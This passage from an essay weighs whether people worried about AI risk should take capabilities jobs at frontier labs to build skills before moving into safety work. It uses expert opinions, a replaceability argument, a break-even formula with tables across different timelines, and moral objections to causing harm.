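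Expert 3 explained why lost time could be very harmful. Some alignment problems may have to be solved one step at a time, so adding researchers doesn't help much. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only five years after AGI arrives before someone causes a disaster. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they must have started at least ten years before AGI, and each year of acceleration removes one of those ten.

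Expert 8 believed instead that shortening timelines now does little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being better prepared when the critical period comes. That was easier to believe when the critical period looked distant. Expert 4 noted that if AGI arrives sooner, there is less time for research and for risk-aware people to reach senior posts, but fewer organisations may be building it at that point. Expert 4 thought nobody should be confident about the net effect. Someone planning a career is safer assuming that acceleration does some harm than relying on it being useful.

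### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues that if one applicant turns down a harmful job, another will take it and do much the same damage. So by taking the job, the first applicant adds only the difference between the harm each would do. If the next candidate would do 80% as much harm, the first applicant adds only a fifth of the harm they do in the job.

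A critical post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre asked why MacAskill did not treat the harm done by some finance jobs as a reason to avoid them, and suggested that the reason was his commitment to replaceability. The post cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry could not undo the damage even by donating all the money they had ever made. Each of them could have said that somebody else would have done the job. If that excuse were always sound, nobody would be responsible for harm that people do together.

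80,000 Hours doesn't think the argument is very strong, for practical reasons. Getting an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the runner-up, which means more harm if the work is harmful. Labs also pay very high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests they are short of talented people. If so, an extra applicant increases the total amount of work instead of filling one of a fixed number of posts. The rejected runner-up may also go to a rival lab, in which case the industry still gains almost one worker.

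Replaceability also applies to safety jobs. When a fellowship accepts one applicant in twenty, the runner-up may be nearly as good as the person chosen. Anyone who discounts the harm of a lab job because others want it should also discount the good they would do in a sought-after safety job. If both fall by four-fifths, the number of safety years needed to offset a capabilities year does not change. The discount on safety work is smaller for senior researchers who could supervise others, because safety employers struggle to find them.

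### The claim that the detour costs 10%

A forum commenter argued that most risk-aware juniors should take capabilities jobs, preferably building applications instead of AGI, because safety is so crowded. The commenter said that ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on alignment, so a year of capabilities work would cancel only a tenth of the impact of a year of alignment work. By this estimate, someone who did one year of each would have 10% less impact than someone who did only the year of alignment (1 − 0.1 = 0.9).

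Two years of alignment work would have achieved 2 units, so a person who spends the first year in a capabilities job and the second on alignment achieves 55% less. To catch up, they would have to be 2.1 times as productive in the second year as they would have been without the capabilities job.

The commenter had in mind people who can't get a safety job or a place on a fellowship. If such a person would otherwise have done nothing useful in the first year, one year of alignment is the right comparison, and the answer is 10%. The figure for the same job can therefore be 10% or 55%, depending on what else the person could do.

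The ten-to-one ratio is uncertain. Someone involved with MATS guessed on a forum that one new safety researcher offsets closer to 100 new capabilities researchers, but said ten was not a crazy figure. The guess is about median researchers, though, and a frontier lab's pretraining team probably has few of those.

### The break-even chance of switching

A simple formula combines harm, time and the alternative. One unit is the value of a year of this person's work on the direct route, and five quantities matter:

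- *T* is the number of years left in which safety work can make a difference.
- *c* is the number of years the person plans to spend on capabilities.
- *m* is their yearly output in safety work after the switch.
- *h* is the harm done by each year of capabilities work.
- *d* is the average yearly value of their best alternative.

Someone who switches on time does (*T* − *c*) × *m* of good and *c* × *h* of harm. Someone who never switches stays in capabilities throughout and does *T* × *h* of harm. The alternative is worth *T* × *d*. If the chance of switching is *p*, the lab job is worth *p* × (*T* − *c*) × (*m* + *h*) − *T* × *h*, and setting this equal to *T* × *d* gives the lowest chance of switching at which the plan pays:

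*p* = *T*(*d* + *h*) / ((*T* − *c*)(*m* + *h*))

An illustrative engineer has ten years left, plans to spend two of them at a lab, would be twice as productive in safety work afterwards, and does a tenth of a unit of harm a year. If a safety job is open to them now, *d* is 1 and the break-even chance is 11/16.8, or 65%. If nothing useful is open to them, *d* is 0 and the chance is 1/16.8, or 6%. The next table varies the time left and the alternative, with everything else held the same. The middle column could describe someone whose ordinary job pays for half a week of independent safety research.

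| Years left (*T*) | Safety job open now (*d* = 1) | Half as useful (*d* = 0.5) | Nothing useful (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% | 31% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 87% | 48% | 8% |
| 4 | More than 100% | 57% | 10% |

With four years left and a safety job available, the plan does worse than taking that job now, even if the engineer is certain to switch. Two years of safety work at twice the effectiveness would only match the four ordinary years the engineer could have spent in the safety job, and the capabilities work would still have done harm. If the engineer stayed in capabilities for one year instead of two, the plan would break even at a 70% chance of switching, assuming the engineer could learn as much in one year as in two.

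The harm done by a year of capabilities work affects the break-even chance far more for people without a good alternative. With ten years left, raising *h* from 0.05 to 1.1, the lowest and highest values in the earlier table, moves the break-even chance from 64% to 85% for the person with a safety job on offer, and from 3% to 44% for the person without one. Even if capabilities work did no harm, the first person would need a 63% chance of switching, because they would give up two years of safety work to be at the lab.

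The assumed doubling of productivity is generous because it is relative to someone who has spent the same years learning in a safety job, not a beginner. If the lab made the engineer 1.5 times as productive, the break-even chance with a safety job open would rise from 65% to 86%. If it made them three times as productive, the chance would fall to 44%.

Some people who never switch to safety still leave capabilities, by retiring or joining companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. If everyone who failed to switch left after two years, a person with no alternative job would need only a 1% chance of switching to break even. But people who stay also get promoted, and a senior researcher speeds up capabilities more than a junior one. If harm rose to half a unit a year from the third year on, the break-even chance would be 71% for someone with a safety job open to them and 21% for someone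 with no alternative. There is still no measured follow-through rate to compare with these thresholds.

Setting *d* = 0 is also extreme, since it assumes a person who would do nothing useful for the whole period. Most people whom safety employers reject this year can take a harmless job and apply again next year, perhaps with better skills, so the 6% figure is too low for them.

### How many years are left

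If 25 years are left, which fits the "next few decades" in the 80,000 Hours review, the illustrative engineer with a safety job on offer needs a 57% chance of later switching to safety work. If five years are left, as the job board's newer estimate suggests, the engineer needs an 87% chance, with everything else unchanged.

Todd's current advice rests on three scenarios he set out for 80,000 Hours. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI may follow around 2030 or sooner. In the second, shortages such as limited computing power delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the third, today's methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. He said that the more time a person has, the better it is to build career capital and explore options.

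Todd thinks younger people should generally aim at the slower scenario, while established people, who have less left to learn, can concentrate on the fast one. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, and someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore partly disagrees with people who conclude that everyone should act as if the fast scenario were true because it is the most worrying, as the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks the best year to aim for balances a person's growing ability to help against the shrinking opportunity to make a difference.

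His comparison with a new graduate doesn't give a value for *m*, because a person on the direct route would gain experience during those ten years too. His advice also makes the capabilities plan look worst for people who already have skills. With eight years left, the illustrative junior needs a 70% chance of switching if a safety job is open. For an experienced person who expects to have three years left, a two-year stay can't be worthwhile.

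In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview from May 2026, Todd said that career capital now deserves somewhat less weight, but that nobody should ignore it. He advised planning over five or ten years, since useful work may continue after AGI arrives. For example, he said a person who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year after roughly four or five years.

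The exact figure is slightly worse, because someone who produces nothing during the year needs five more years to catch up. Over five years, including the training year, they achieve 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5. To break even in that time they need a gain of 25%, or less if they do something useful while training. Todd added that many people can gain more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

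Neither of Todd's examples requires a capabilities job. If the year did a tenth of a unit of harm, the productivity gain needed over five years would rise only from 25% to 27.5%. The risk of not returning to safety work matters much more. If the person had only an even chance of switching back, and would otherwise stay in capabilities, they would have to become 2.65 times as productive. Todd's case for a year of training is therefore strong for a course or fellowship that leads straight back to safety work, but much weaker for a lab job that many people never leave.

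Most people are unsure which scenario they are in. Because every term in the formula grows in step with *T*, they can use the average number of years left, provided they expect at least *c* years in every scenario. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to three years, 40% to eight and 20% to thirty. The average is 10.4 years, and the break-even chance is 65% if a safety job is open to them. If they rule out the thirty-year plateau and split the rest evenly, the average falls to 5.5 years and the break-even chance rises to 82%. The 65% figure depends heavily on a one-in-five chance that AI stalls for decades, the scenario in which their decision is least urgent.

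Some years may also matter more than others. One forum commenter thought that more than half of most people's impact was over five years away, because safety work matters most in the final rush before powerful AI. Another replied that once AI does the research itself, the outcome will largely depend on methods people have already developed. A third pointed out that people will still have to implement those methods, and that more advanced models make better test subjects. With ten years left, the break-even chance with a safety job open would fall from 65% to 60% if each of the last five years counted double, and rise to 70% if each of the first five did.

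Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, reports two forecasts of when AI will begin automating AI research. Forecasters whom Todd considered well calibrated gave about a 10% chance that it would happen during 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that it would happen by the end of 2028. A person who joined a lab in January 2027 and stayed for two years would leave just as the period covered by Clark's forecast ended.

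Todd thinks that partly automating a job makes the remaining human work more valuable, and that this applies to AI research, where whatever AI can't yet do becomes the bottleneck. That could make lab experience worth more to a safety team, raising *m*. But it would raise *h* too, because the people who clear the last bottlenecks would speed up AI more than any researcher does today.

### The objection that the work is wrong whatever the sum

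80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers someone who joins a political campaign they think harmful in order to make connections for later. Taking a capabilities job to prepare for later safety work follows the same reasoning. The article generally advises against seriously harmful jobs, partly because people overestimate the benefits and the job can damage their character and reputation. It urges particular caution when the person also stands to gain money or status. Todd gave a similar warning to The Cognitive Revolution, calling it very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, well-paid company.

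Expert 5 made the strongest form of the objection, telling 80,000 Hours that as long as nobody has a plan for surviving AGI, it is unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being" to publish capabilities advances, release models openly or attract more people and money to the field. The expert said risk-aware people who need a job should work for a company that isn't pushing the frontier and make sure its research will stay closed. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that nobody can know how close the danger is, so all work on scaling the leading labs' models is "net irresponsible".

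On the podcast, Mowshowitz objected directly to the career-capital argument. He said a person can reasonably take a real safety role at a lab that does legitimate safety work. But he thought it was clearly wrong to take a job at OpenAI or DeepMind to build career capital while directly building technology he considers dangerous. "Do not be one of those people," he said of those who advance the frontier, though he added that they aren't necessarily bad people, because they presumably see the world differently.

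Part of this is still a claim about consequences. Mowshowitz said that the career-capital position was indefensible for anyone who shared roughly his view of the risk, and Expert 3 thought that hastening disaster completely outweighed any benefit from knowing or influencing capabilities researchers. In the formula, that means a very large *h*. If ten years remain, the person is certain to switch to safety work, and they have nothing useful to do instead, the illustrative plan still does more good than harm unless each year of capabilities work undoes more than eight years of safety work. People who believe that disaster is almost certain and that extra time is the only hope may well accept a figure that high.

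Showing that later safety work would outweigh the harm from earlier acceleration doesn't answer a moral objection to causing that harm. 80,000 Hours' article suggests comparing the size of the benefits with the size of the harm. 80,000 Hours' impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would demand more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect rather than the means of achieving the benefits, 2 to 5 times may be enough. These ratios apply when the size of the benefits is certain, but the benefits of later safety work are uncertain.

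The illustrative engineer with ten years and no alternative would do 16 units of good and 0.2 of harm if certain to switch to safety work, a ratio of 80 to 1. With an even chance of switching, the expected good is 8 and the expected harm 0.6, or about 13 to 1. With a safety job already open and an 80% chance of switching, the extra good is about 8 times the harm. 80,000 Hours estimated that donations from an average finance job could do over 50 times as much good as the job did harm, and still thought this did not obviously settle the matter.

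Acceleration seems more like a side effect than a means of gaining career capital, since the engineer would learn just as much if their work happened to make no difference to when powerful AI arrived. But they still need the work to succeed, because a reputation for failed training runs is poor career capital. The public also hasn't been asked to consent to faster AI, and when the people harmed haven't consented, the article advises against the job in most cases where the benefits are less than 100 times the harm.

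Defenders of the career-capital argument reply that a strict rule against contributing to harm forbids too much. It would rule out driving a lorry, which puts strangers at risk without their consent, and much alignment research, which also speeds up AI. 80,000 Hours calls it "too extreme and dogmatic" to say that nobody may ever cause harm as part of a plan to do more good. This is a good answer to an absolute ban on acceleration, but a weaker one to Mowshowitz, who allows safety work and objects only to a small set of jobs at the frontier.

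Someone who shares his doubts may not lose much by acting on them. Suppose a job at an AI company that isn't pushing the frontier does no harm and would make the engineer 1.5 times as productive in later safety work, while the lab job would make them twice as productive. Suppose also that the engineer is equally likely to switch after two years in either job, and that ten years remain. If the chance of switching is 27%, as in the earlier illustration of how commitment fades, the lab job is better by less than four months of direct safety work. If it is 50%, the lab job's advantage is about 17 months, and below 21% the harmless job is better.
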